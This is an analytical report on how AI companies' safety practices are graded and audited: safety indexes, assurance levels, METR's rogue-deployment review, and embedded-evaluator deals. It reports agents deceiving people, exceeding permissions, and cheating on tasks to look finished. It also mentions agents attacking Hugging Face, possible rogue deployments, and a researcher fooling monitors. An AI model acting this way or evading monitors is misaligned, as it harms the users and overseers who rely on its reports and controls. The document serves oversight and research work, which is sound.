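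Anthropic had the highest overall score. Reviewers praised the detail in its safety framework and its tests of whether models can do AI research or might scheme against their developers. Anthropic was the only company to publish both its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives its models) and a specification of how the models should behave. The institute recommended that Anthropic restore its commitment to pause, state its thresholds in numbers and strengthen its safeguards for military use. One reviewer noted that nobody had independently audited its safety evaluations.

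Even Anthropic earned a D+ in existential safety. Reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" at any of the three leading companies. These companies scored above the rest because of their research and their support for outside researchers, so the D+ does not show that Anthropic has a workable plan for controlling more advanced AI.

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. It had published a framework with more detail on how it identifies risks, and it pays outsiders who find flaws related to catastrophic harm. But reviewers complained that the framework does not disclose thresholds and gives the board no power over deployment. Meta's written whistleblowing policy looked reasonable, but reviewers marked the company down because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a critic and suppressed dissent in other cases.

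Z.ai was more open than the other Chinese companies and had some systems for responding to incidents, but it had published no safety framework and had no clear whistleblowing channel. The institute attributes Z.ai's grade in this area largely to Chinese regulation. Chinese companies tend to follow laws and government standards, including drafts, while American ones more often publish voluntary commitments. The institute therefore gave reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules for each domain. This makes the comparison fairer, but it means Z.ai's grade partly reflects its government's choices.

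### How disclosure affects the grades

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also has difficulty telling poor practice from poor disclosure. A company that exaggerates its precautions could therefore be graded too high, and one that does careful work but doesn't disclose it could be graded too low.

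Changes in who answered the survey give some idea of how much disclosure affects scores. Between the two editions, Meta started answering it and xAI stopped. Meta was the only company whose score rose, while xAI's fell by 0.52. The scores of the four companies that answered both times fell less, by between 0.01 and 0.24.

This pattern is suggestive, but other things also changed. Meta had published a detailed safety report on its new model, Muse Spark. Reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used its Grok model to create sexual images of children. DeepSeek, which replied to neither survey, fell slightly further than xAI.

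Replying also helps a company directly, because one of the ten information-sharing indicators is whether it completed the survey. Another is whether it endorsed the institute's own October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could decline to sign for reasons unrelated to the quality of its safety work. With equal weights, these two indicators would make up only a thirtieth of the overall score, enough to affect a close result.

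Openness can also hurt a company. Only OpenAI disclosed when its external testing took place relative to internal use, reporting that outside testers finished after a period of broad internal use. It was then the only company told to assess these risks earlier, though some of the companies that didn't disclose their timing may have tested just as late or not at all.

Reviewers also disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. In governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. All three received an F. Such a low grade shows that a company has given outsiders no reason for confidence, but it doesn't establish that the company mistreats its staff.

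Mistral made a different complaint, telling Axios that the index penalises developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Its business customers decide how to adapt and deploy the models and can add the safety controls they need.

Mistral's argument is reasonable for some indicators. One covers whether a developer prevents people from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard once the weights are public. But a company that releases open weights can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and Mistral had published neither. Safety controls that a careful customer adds also don't restrict a malicious user who downloads the same model.

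### How far to trust the grades

The institute kept all 35 indicators from the winter edition, which makes grades easier to compare over time. It added two indicators, on major safety incidents and military use, both in the current-harms domain, so comparisons are weakest there. Another strength is that reviewers grade against absolute standards, so a company cannot earn an A merely by being better than its rivals. This only works if reviewers have a similar idea of what an A requires, and outsiders can't check whether they do because the reviewers' grades are confidential.

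The published grading sheets are the best reason to take the index seriously, because they let readers compare the panel's conclusions with the evidence. For example, the report states that no company ran a human uplift trial on the flagship model the index covers. Such a trial measures how much a model helps people cause harm. Yet Google DeepMind's entry in the grading sheet lists preliminary results from an outside laboratory trial of this kind. Both may be correct, because the entry draws partly on a report about an earlier model.

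Large gaps between companies are fairly reliable. Google DeepMind finished 0.69 points ahead of Meta. Different reviewers or weights would be unlikely to close that gap, because Meta's grades would have to rise by about two steps on average across the domains. The 0.01-point gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is meaningless, so Z.ai's fifth place is not an achievement.

Several reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI, so they may also overlook the same problems, and averaging their grades would not correct for this. The institute acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements. It also warns that its focus on documented practices may lead it to undervalue safety culture, which is hard to observe from outside.

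### Other scorecards

AI Lab Watch is the work of one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, who also wrote the 2025 critique of OpenAI's framework. *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* presented a rebuilt version that readers could explore by company or topic. The new version gave companies percentage scores, and a commenter asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean.

In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" but thought they were much better than nothing. He saw the site mostly as a collection of information. A single author can apply one set of priorities consistently, whereas the AI Safety Index has to combine the priorities of seven people. But readers of a single-author scorecard depend on one person's judgement, and on that person having time to update it. The site's last update was in September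 2025, so it covers none of the events of 2026.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, used the Seoul Commitment Tracker for a narrower purpose, to check whether the sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments had kept their promise to publish a safety framework. In February 2025, it found that most, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had failed to meet every part of the promise.

A tracker like this has a clear advantage over a general scorecard because the companies themselves agreed to the standard, but assessors still have to decide what counts as keeping a promise. Around the same time, METR listed Meta and xAI among the companies that had published a framework, although xAI's was only a draft. METR was recording whether a document existed, while the Midas Project was checking whether it contained everything the company had promised.

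Other assessors avoid the disclosure problem by testing the models themselves. The AI safety startup Gray Swan runs a Frontier Hazard Tracker with 17 tests of how models behave as agents. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on 0.8% of one set of tasks, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated on 62.8%. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best in a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attackers given up to 15 attempts succeeded against it 2.3% of the time.

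A single grade for Google would hide both results. Gray Swan also doesn't need the company's cooperation or have to rely on its word about how a model behaves. It developed 12 other new tests with Nvidia, which could raise doubts about its independence, but one of Nvidia's models came last on prompt injection, with attackers succeeding 94.3% of the time. Tests like these can't show who has the power to stop a release or how a company treats employees who object, so they complement an index of company practices but can't replace it.

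### Do scorecards change what companies do?

The Future of Life Institute hopes its grades will create "reputational pressure" to meet higher standards. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's press release for the winter edition, called the replies from five companies a win for transparency. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios in July that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions.

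Tegmark may well have heard this from the companies, but he also has a stake in the index's success. He pointed out that more than half of the companies had replied, compared with little or no interest at first. But only five companies replied for each of the last two editions, out of eight in the winter and nine in the summer.

The institute's recommendations are a better test because readers can check whether companies followed them. In December 2025, it advised Meta to complete the survey and disclose more about its safety tests, and Meta had done both by June. Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy, as it had promised.

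Companies were slower to follow advice that would have limited their freedom. The institute asked Anthropic and OpenAI to make their thresholds measurable, and asked DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to publish safety frameworks. It had to repeat all four requests in July. In the meantime, Anthropic, which ranked highest in both editions, gave up its promise to pause.

Even the improvements may have had other causes. The institute notes that several companies updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the European Union and the United States. Reviewers also saw a change in Meta's attitude to AI risk after a leadership reshuffle.

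Improvements in disclosure may not last either. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58, then fell to 40 in 2025, partly because the criteria changed, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

Scorecards may have led some companies to publish more, but there is little sign so far that they have led any company to accept a stricter limit on what it builds or releases. Stronger evidence of their influence would come from internal records showing that a grade affected a decision, or from a comparison of graded and ungraded practices before and after a scorecard edition is published.

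## How much confidence can an outside review give?

Scorecards depend mainly on what companies choose to publish. Reviewers with access to a company's models, documents and staff can check some of what it publishes. But a statement that independent reviewers found no serious problems could be based on two weeks of reading or a year of investigation.

That statement is more reassuring the more likely the reviewers were to find a problem if one existed. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company has a serious safety flaw, and that reviewers never report a flaw that isn't there. If they would catch a real one half the time, a clean review lowers the chance to about 11%. If they would catch it nine times out of ten, the chance falls to about 2%. But if the company hides the flaw so well that reviewers would find it only one time in twenty, the chance is still about 19%.

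Nobody can yet measure these detection rates for AI audits. Brundage and colleagues therefore describe in words how thorough an audit was and what the auditors took on trust. Their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) apply to the audit, not the company, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Auditors mostly look for mistakes and carelessness at the two lower levels, and also try to rule out deliberate deception at the two higher levels.

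| Level | Scope | Access | What auditors take on trust | Deception they could rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | One AI system, over weeks or a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; its written reasoning; a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | None |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | One or more systems and wider company practices, over months | Some of the model's internal workings; safety cases; samples of training logs; computing records; interviews across departments | That the areas they sample are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving them | Selective reporting of test results, but not sustained concealment |
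| AAL-3 (high) | All company activities, over several years | Everything inside the models; training data; any employee, system or decision; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including large secret training runs |
| AAL-4 (very high) | The whole company, continuously | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware inspections and visits at short notice | That well-studied cryptography is sound and nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |

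In an AAL-1 audit, a small team runs its own tests for dangerous abilities, reads the documents the company provides and interviews a few key staff. The team might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The company could be running a more dangerous model internally without the auditors knowing. People in some industries would not call such limited work an audit, but Brundage and colleagues include it because it adds something to a company's own assessment.

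AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat some of the company's tests, compare its written policies with what staff say happens, and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. But they work from samples. If a company has 400 versions of its models and one lacks safeguards, auditors who examine 20 at random have a 5% chance of finding it, and no chance if the company leaves it off the list they sample from.

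At AAL-3, the auditors can look at anything, and someone other than the company pays them. They also track how the company uses its computing power, so a large secret training run would show up as a gap in the records. The company would have to tamper with the monitoring to deceive them.

AAL-4 is based partly on arms control verification. Several independent teams would inspect the company, take apart sample chips to look for tampering, and reward whistleblowers who reveal unrecorded computing power. Brundage and colleagues think this might be necessary if the United States and China agreed on common safety rules, since neither would trust the other's claims of compliance.

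Audits are estimated to cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the top two levels, though these estimates are very uncertain. These are small sums for a leading developer, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to an audit.

### Why the top two levels are not yet feasible

For now, Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The most advanced could be defined, for example, as companies that in the past year have produced a system within three months of the state of the art. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be practical by the middle of the year. They thought significant investment might make AAL-3 possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by the end of that year.

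A basic difficulty at the higher levels is that auditors need to know the company has not left out anything important, and small actions can have large consequences. An engineer can disable a safety feature in moments, or carry a copy of the weights out of a data centre. Researchers are working on "proof of training", which would let a company show how it used its computing power to produce a model. It would help auditors find secret training runs, but wouldn't reveal every small change.

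Another obstacle is that the information most likely to convince a sceptic is often what a thief would most want. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, could let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model, but they still take too much computing power to be practical for frontier models. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that hides the model from the evaluator and the tests from the company, but so far only with small models that were not in commercial use.

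Companies have reason to worry about what auditors might leak. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents, both listed in its *Updates*. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's own systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An AAL-3 auditor would hold far more valuable secrets and be a more attractive target.

Even a complete and secure audit can go out of date within days. The top two levels therefore require automatic alerts when a company changes something important. Auditors would also have to decide how large a change must be to require another review, and the field has not agreed on an answer.

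### Outside assessment in December 2025

Most of the practice that Brundage and colleagues described at the end of 2025 fell below even the first level. Most assessors had black-box access, meaning they could send prompts to a model and read its answers. Those who got access before a launch rarely had it more than a few weeks ahead, and some had only days. Assessors hardly ever saw training data, the model's internal workings or basic documents about how the company had trained it.

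Assessors also had practical problems. Some companies allowed very few queries, or invalidated earlier results by updating the model during the evaluation. Companies often declined to promise that they would not train on the assessors' test questions. Most assessments were done only once, and outsiders seldom had a chance to retest a product before the company released later changes to it.

Brundage and colleagues also knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture and no outside testing of Chinese models before release. They estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time in specialised organisations that assess frontier AI. Part of this account comes from their own experience, because companies' contracts with assessors are usually confidential.

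METR's review of an Anthropic report about sabotage, published in October 2025, was one of the best from this period. Anthropic had examined the risk that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, would deliberately undermine the people or organisations using them. METR read the unredacted report and studied Anthropic's methods, test results, and information about safeguards and how people were using the models. It agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk. Because METR had seen the full text, it could also say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.

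Brundage and colleagues placed this review at AAL-1, the lowest level, even though three of them worked at METR and so had some stake in the rating. The review showed that knowledgeable outsiders who had seen Anthropic's evidence found its argument sound, but it could not show that Anthropic had given METR all the relevant evidence.

Access has improved since then, at least for METR. In 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and sections of two broader Risk Reports, one of them after an 11-week investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR staff also spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. In August, METR announced that it had secured around $71 million in commitments in six months, which should help it do more such work.

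These improvements have mostly happened at companies that invited METR to review them, and a company that doesn't want a review can usually still avoid one.

### METR's review of four companies

METR's most ambitious review in the first half of 2026 covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR had announced plans to assess companies periodically and combine the results into industry-wide reports. The first exercise ran from 16 February to 16 March.

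METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concerns the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which a group of AI agents runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. A review tied to one model's public release could easily miss a rogue deployment among agents that only the company's staff use. Assessors who follow a regular schedule don't have to wait for a launch.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each company also answered a questionnaire and supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was improving. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public details METR could disclose. In May, METR published a single report on all four. The companies could not veto it, but they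 saw a draft a week in advance, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

METR organised its evidence as a detective might, under means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises what it found.

- **Means** covers the harmful actions that agents were capable of. They could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, especially when it was cheap to check whether the work was correct. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent's moves.
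- **Motive** covers whether agents might attempt something harmful. When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to finish, or to look as though they had. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.
- **Opportunity** covers whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards. The most advanced models had to reason in writing to solve hard problems, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. Monitors had caught many real cases of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied and some could be fooled.

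The evidence on opportunity includes the three-week test at Anthropic, in which a METR researcher played a misbehaving AI agent. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's private notes and brainstorming, as they can read a model's chain of thought. METR therefore thought that current models would find it very hard to defeat these monitors.

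METR's evidence about models' motives came more from incidents than from tests designed to reveal bad intentions. It collected these incidents from companies' public documents and private disclosures, and from its own evaluations. Relying on incidents avoids the problem that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, but METR could miss incidents that a company had not noticed or shared.

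METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very difficult to shut down.

### How much METR's review can show

METR is unusually open about the weaknesses of its exercise. A company could withdraw at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not have told the public. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company left because it disliked the results, and the four companies in the report may be the ones with the least to hide.

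The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted these changes in the report only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It states that the other redactions removed nothing important to those conclusions. Some supporting details were removed without notice, so readers have to trust METR's judgement that they didn't matter much.

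METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim when it was neither easy to defend nor especially relevant to the risk. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. As a result, the report is more useful for judging the risk across the industry than for deciding which of the four companies is most careful.

These choices partly reflect METR's need for good relationships with the companies. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but accepts free access to models. It stands by its findings and says future assessments should have clearer rules on what companies must disclose.

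The exercise went beyond AAL-1 because METR examined companies as well as individual models, worked over several months, and received information about internal monitoring and past incidents. The hands-on test at Anthropic is also closer to what Brundage and colleagues expect at AAL-2.

But AAL-2 auditors must base their conclusions mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves, and METR still relied on the companies' word for some important points. For example, the companies told METR that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. If that was wrong, the written reasoning could be a poorer guide to what the models were doing, and METR's confidence in monitoring would be less justified. METR also asked for each company's most capable models, but its summary doesn't describe any independent check that it received them. The summary also doesn't mention computing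 records or records of governance decisions among the information METR obtained.

The report is therefore best described as an AAL-1 review of four companies, with some AAL-2 work on monitoring at Anthropic. Someone could reasonably argue for a higher level, because Brundage and colleagues call their levels preliminary sketches and don't explain how to grade a mixed review. Whatever the level, it would apply only to rogue deployments, because METR did not set out to assess whether an intruder could steal the weights or whether customers could misuse the models.

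The review also covered only a limited period. METR published it about two months after that period ended, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face two months later. METR had warned that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible in the coming months. It carried out a second exercise between August and October. Repeating the exercise addresses this problem better than a single review does, but it still falls well short of continuous monitoring.

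### What Enron and the Boeing 737 MAX teach about false assurance

A weak audit can be worse than none if people rely on it and stop looking for problems themselves. Financial auditing and aviation have far more experience with outside scrutiny than AI does, and both have still had disastrous failures.

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal in 2001. Enron paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. These fees gave Andersen a strong reason to keep Enron happy, and the consulting meant it could end up auditing work it had helped design.

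After the scandal, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted such conflicts of interest and created a board to inspect auditors. The inspectors have since repeatedly raised concerns about carelessness and box-ticking. Many people still think a clean audit means there is no fraud, but auditors offer only "reasonable assurance" and have a poor record of detecting deliberate deception. The AALs are partly meant to avoid this misunderstanding by stating which kinds of deception an audit could have missed.

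The companies don't pay METR, so it does not have Andersen's exact problem. But it needs their cooperation to do this work, and the prospect of losing access could influence an assessor much as the prospect of losing fees does. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could pay for audits. This would reduce auditors' financial dependence on the companies, but auditors would still need a right of access that a company could not withdraw after a critical report.

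Independence is also difficult because so few people have the necessary skills. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim describes AI companies hiring many of the outside experts who might otherwise criticise them. One of his examples is Dean Ball, who contributed to the auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues and joined OpenAI about five months after it appeared. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors, but accept that long ones could leave too few qualified auditors. As a compromise, recent employees could do specific technical work under a lead auditor who has no stake in the company.

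Aviation has an excellent safety record overall, which makes the Boeing 737 MAX case more worrying. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The US aviation regulator had gradually delegated more of its work to Boeing, until the company was certifying 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator's interests, but in internal surveys, 39% reported "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Managers who wanted to keep to the schedule often overruled technical experts.

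Airlines and passengers saw an aircraft with official approval and had little reason to know how much of the checking Boeing had done. An outside review of an AI model can also seem more independent than it is if the reviewers mostly read the developer's own test results. They might spot a flaw in the reasoning, but they are much less likely to notice that someone ran a test badly or left out an awkward result. Reviewers can reduce this risk by repeating some of the tests and talking privately to the people who ran them.

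The regulator's weak technical expertise was also part of the problem. Brundage and colleagues note that governments struggle to match private-sector salaries, and use this to argue for private auditors under public supervision. Private auditors can fail too, as Enron's did, so the case for this arrangement depends heavily on how strong the supervision is.

### Auditing without settled standards

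A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with established accounting rules. In the European Union, manufacturers test many products against shared technical standards, and an accredited outside body checks the riskier ones. Frontier AI has no comparable rules or standards. Organisations disagree about what counts as a dangerous capability and what a model must do to pass a test, and current laws mostly require companies to have safety policies without specifying what the policies must achieve.

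Critics can object that it is too early to audit AI companies. Without agreed standards, an auditor may approve whatever a company already does, and a company can look for the most lenient auditor. Writing detailed rules now might not help, because AI changes within months while formal standards often take years to develop, and companies may learn to satisfy the rules without becoming safer.

Brundage and colleagues accept that no criteria are both detailed enough and widely accepted, but they don't think auditors should wait for them. Much of an auditor's work doesn't require a general standard of safety. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it described, whether it released the same model it tested, and whether staff followed its release process. For judging whether practices are adequate, Brundage and colleagues fall back on company policies, the law and industry best practice.

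They also expect standards to develop through auditing. Auditors who work with several companies can see which safeguards work, and an oversight body could set lasting goals while allowing the methods to change. One early standard, AEF-1, comes from a group of evaluation organisations that includes METR. It covers assessors' conduct, including their independence, access and disclosures, but doesn't specify how safe a developer has to be.

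The reply is convincing for factual questions, and several failures in this field have been factual. It is less convincing when an auditor has to decide whether a company has done enough. A company's own policy is a weak standard if the company can relax it, as Zhu found developers often do. Best practice is also of limited help if the whole industry is careless about the same risk.

Another approach, suggested by METR's review, is to estimate the risk directly instead of checking whether a company followed a rule. This can reveal dangers that no policy mentions. But someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and METR can't make that decision for the public. Some researchers have proposed that governments set a maximum level of risk and leave private bodies to work out how companies can stay below it.

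Two competent auditors could agree on the facts about a company and still reach different verdicts. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second team repeat some audits with the same access. If the teams often disagreed, readers would know that a verdict depends heavily on who does the audit.

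## What may embedded evaluators see, and what may they publish?

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, presented this as the first step in a plan to control the pace of AI development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 September that his company would follow Anthropic's example. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic said evaluators would be able to observe training, speak with staff, and examine how the company builds and deploys its models.

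"Employee-like access" is a vague promise, because an engineer who trains models can see far more than someone in sales. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) had pointed out in January that the field had no common framework for describing evaluators' access. The value of the pledges therefore depends on the terms each company later agreed with its evaluators.

### Why evaluators want to work inside

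Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model shortly before release misses the risks of internal use and of weak company procedures. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face breach, which mostly involved an unreleased model, supports it.

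Before the pledges, the terms gave companies much more control. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) said that assessors signed non-disclosure agreements and that OpenAI reviewed and approved their publications. Its sample contract treated anything an assessor created or discovered with an unreleased model as confidential. An assessor who found a serious problem in such a model could not publish the finding without OpenAI's written permission.

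### Anthropic's three tiers of access

Anthropic set out its terms on 15 October. Reuters reported that the company is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but the evaluators may challenge them in public. Those in the third have employee-like access and publication rights similar to those in the second.

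METR has third-tier access. Six of its staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' neural network architecture. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may question them publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

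METR had much less to work with earlier in the year, when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February Risk Report. Its evidence included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Evaluators who work mainly from documents and answers depend on asking the right questions, while those with access to internal systems can also look for problems that nobody at the company has mentioned.

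Withholding a model's architecture from evaluators could matter for safety as well as for trade secrets, because a change in architecture could let the model do more of its reasoning internally, where monitors can't read it. METR could partly make up for the missing information by testing how well the model solves hard problems without writing out its reasoning, but it would have to infer something that Anthropic's engineers already know.

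Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous Risk Report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio broader rights after this review.

In September, Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. It is to cover model evaluations, simulated attacks and whether models behave as intended. A month later, Anthropic said all its partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Accenture had therefore not yet received the access that Anthropic had suggested in September.

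### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for the first phase of its own programme. It said assessors would receive some of the resources its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needed. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints.

Apollo has the most detailed agreement. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the company's control over it or its successors. Mowshowitz quotes the claims from OpenAI's announcement:

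1. Training did not incentivize subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Apollo needs different evidence for each claim. To check the first, it can examine what the graders rewarded during reinforcement learning and whether deceptive answers scored well. The second involves red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke the behaviour, so Apollo can run its own tests and see whether stronger ones provoke it where OpenAI's did not.

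The third claim is the hardest to confirm because doing so means showing that something never happened. Suppose a model attempts subversion in one of every 10,000 internal sessions. An evaluator who read 3,000 sessions chosen at random would have only about a 26% chance of seeing an attempt. Software can search far more sessions, but the result then depends on whether it can recognise subversion. Apollo therefore can't have much confidence in the third claim unless it can also confirm the fourth. It could do that by planting known examples and checking whether OpenAI's monitors catch them.

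METR's work at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this assessment was "less expansive" than the alignment assessment METR had proposed, which would have surveyed misalignment broadly. The two organisations also agreed in principle on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, without settling its scope.

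Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for misaligned behaviour after post-training. It hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions. The second visit could reveal more about OpenAI's deployment gates than the first.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI says this work is mainly for its own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. This makes Goodfire's role closer to a technical contractor's than an auditor's.

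The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI with a smaller pilot that OpenAI ran over the summer with METR and Redwood Research.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer pilot | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | One researcher from each organisation | Six | Six |
| Duration | Three weeks | No end date reported | Four months |
| Systems | Internal code and documentation, on OpenAI devices | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors can use, with three exclusions | Relevant code, data, checkpoints and monitoring records, on OpenAI devices |
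| Staff contact | Some technical staff | Anthropic's September description included speaking with staff | Staff on an approved list, others only through OpenAI |
| Scope | Monitoring of internal agents | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims, for agreed models and periods |
| Payment | None to METR, under its general policy | None, under METR's general policy | OpenAI's general policy is to offer payment |
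| Redaction | OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions | Narrowly defined, and METR can question it publicly | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
| Right to publish | A broad summary | Findings that Anthropic cannot veto | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations |

### The argument over Apollo's scope

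Less than three weeks after the November announcement, Apollo and OpenAI were publicly disagreeing about what Apollo could examine. According to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training".

OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. He said evaluators had access to the company's largest training run to date, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was also disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch, adds that neither side had identified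 a specific request that OpenAI refused.

The run may be OpenAI's largest, as Chen says, and still be only one part of one model's training, as Meinke complains. Apollo could learn a good deal from one reinforcement learning run about whether that run rewarded subversion, but much less about internal use of other models, which it needs to examine for the third claim. If METR is studying the same run, two of OpenAI's four assessors are looking at much the same thing.

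The agreement's wording leaves OpenAI and Apollo room to interpret how much access it grants. OpenAI announced that Apollo's first stage would cover multiple "selected" models and checkpoints. But UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI had also limited access to agreed claims, models and periods. Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, concluded in a memo that this access was insufficient and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. As of early December, Apollo and OpenAI were still negotiating.

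### What a redaction can hide

The summer pilot ran from 21 July to 11 August. Reuters reported on 22 October that OpenAI's staff accompanied the two evaluators on site, and that the devices they used never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. The evaluators found weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed them, but the evaluators had not verified this. The evaluators could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, so readers could not tell how much was missing from the summary.

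Apollo negotiated better terms with OpenAI. OpenAI can withhold information from the evaluators if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It can also ask Apollo to remove confidential material from published reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding makes the company look bad. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and which questions it couldn't assess. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and considers them essential to the arrangement.

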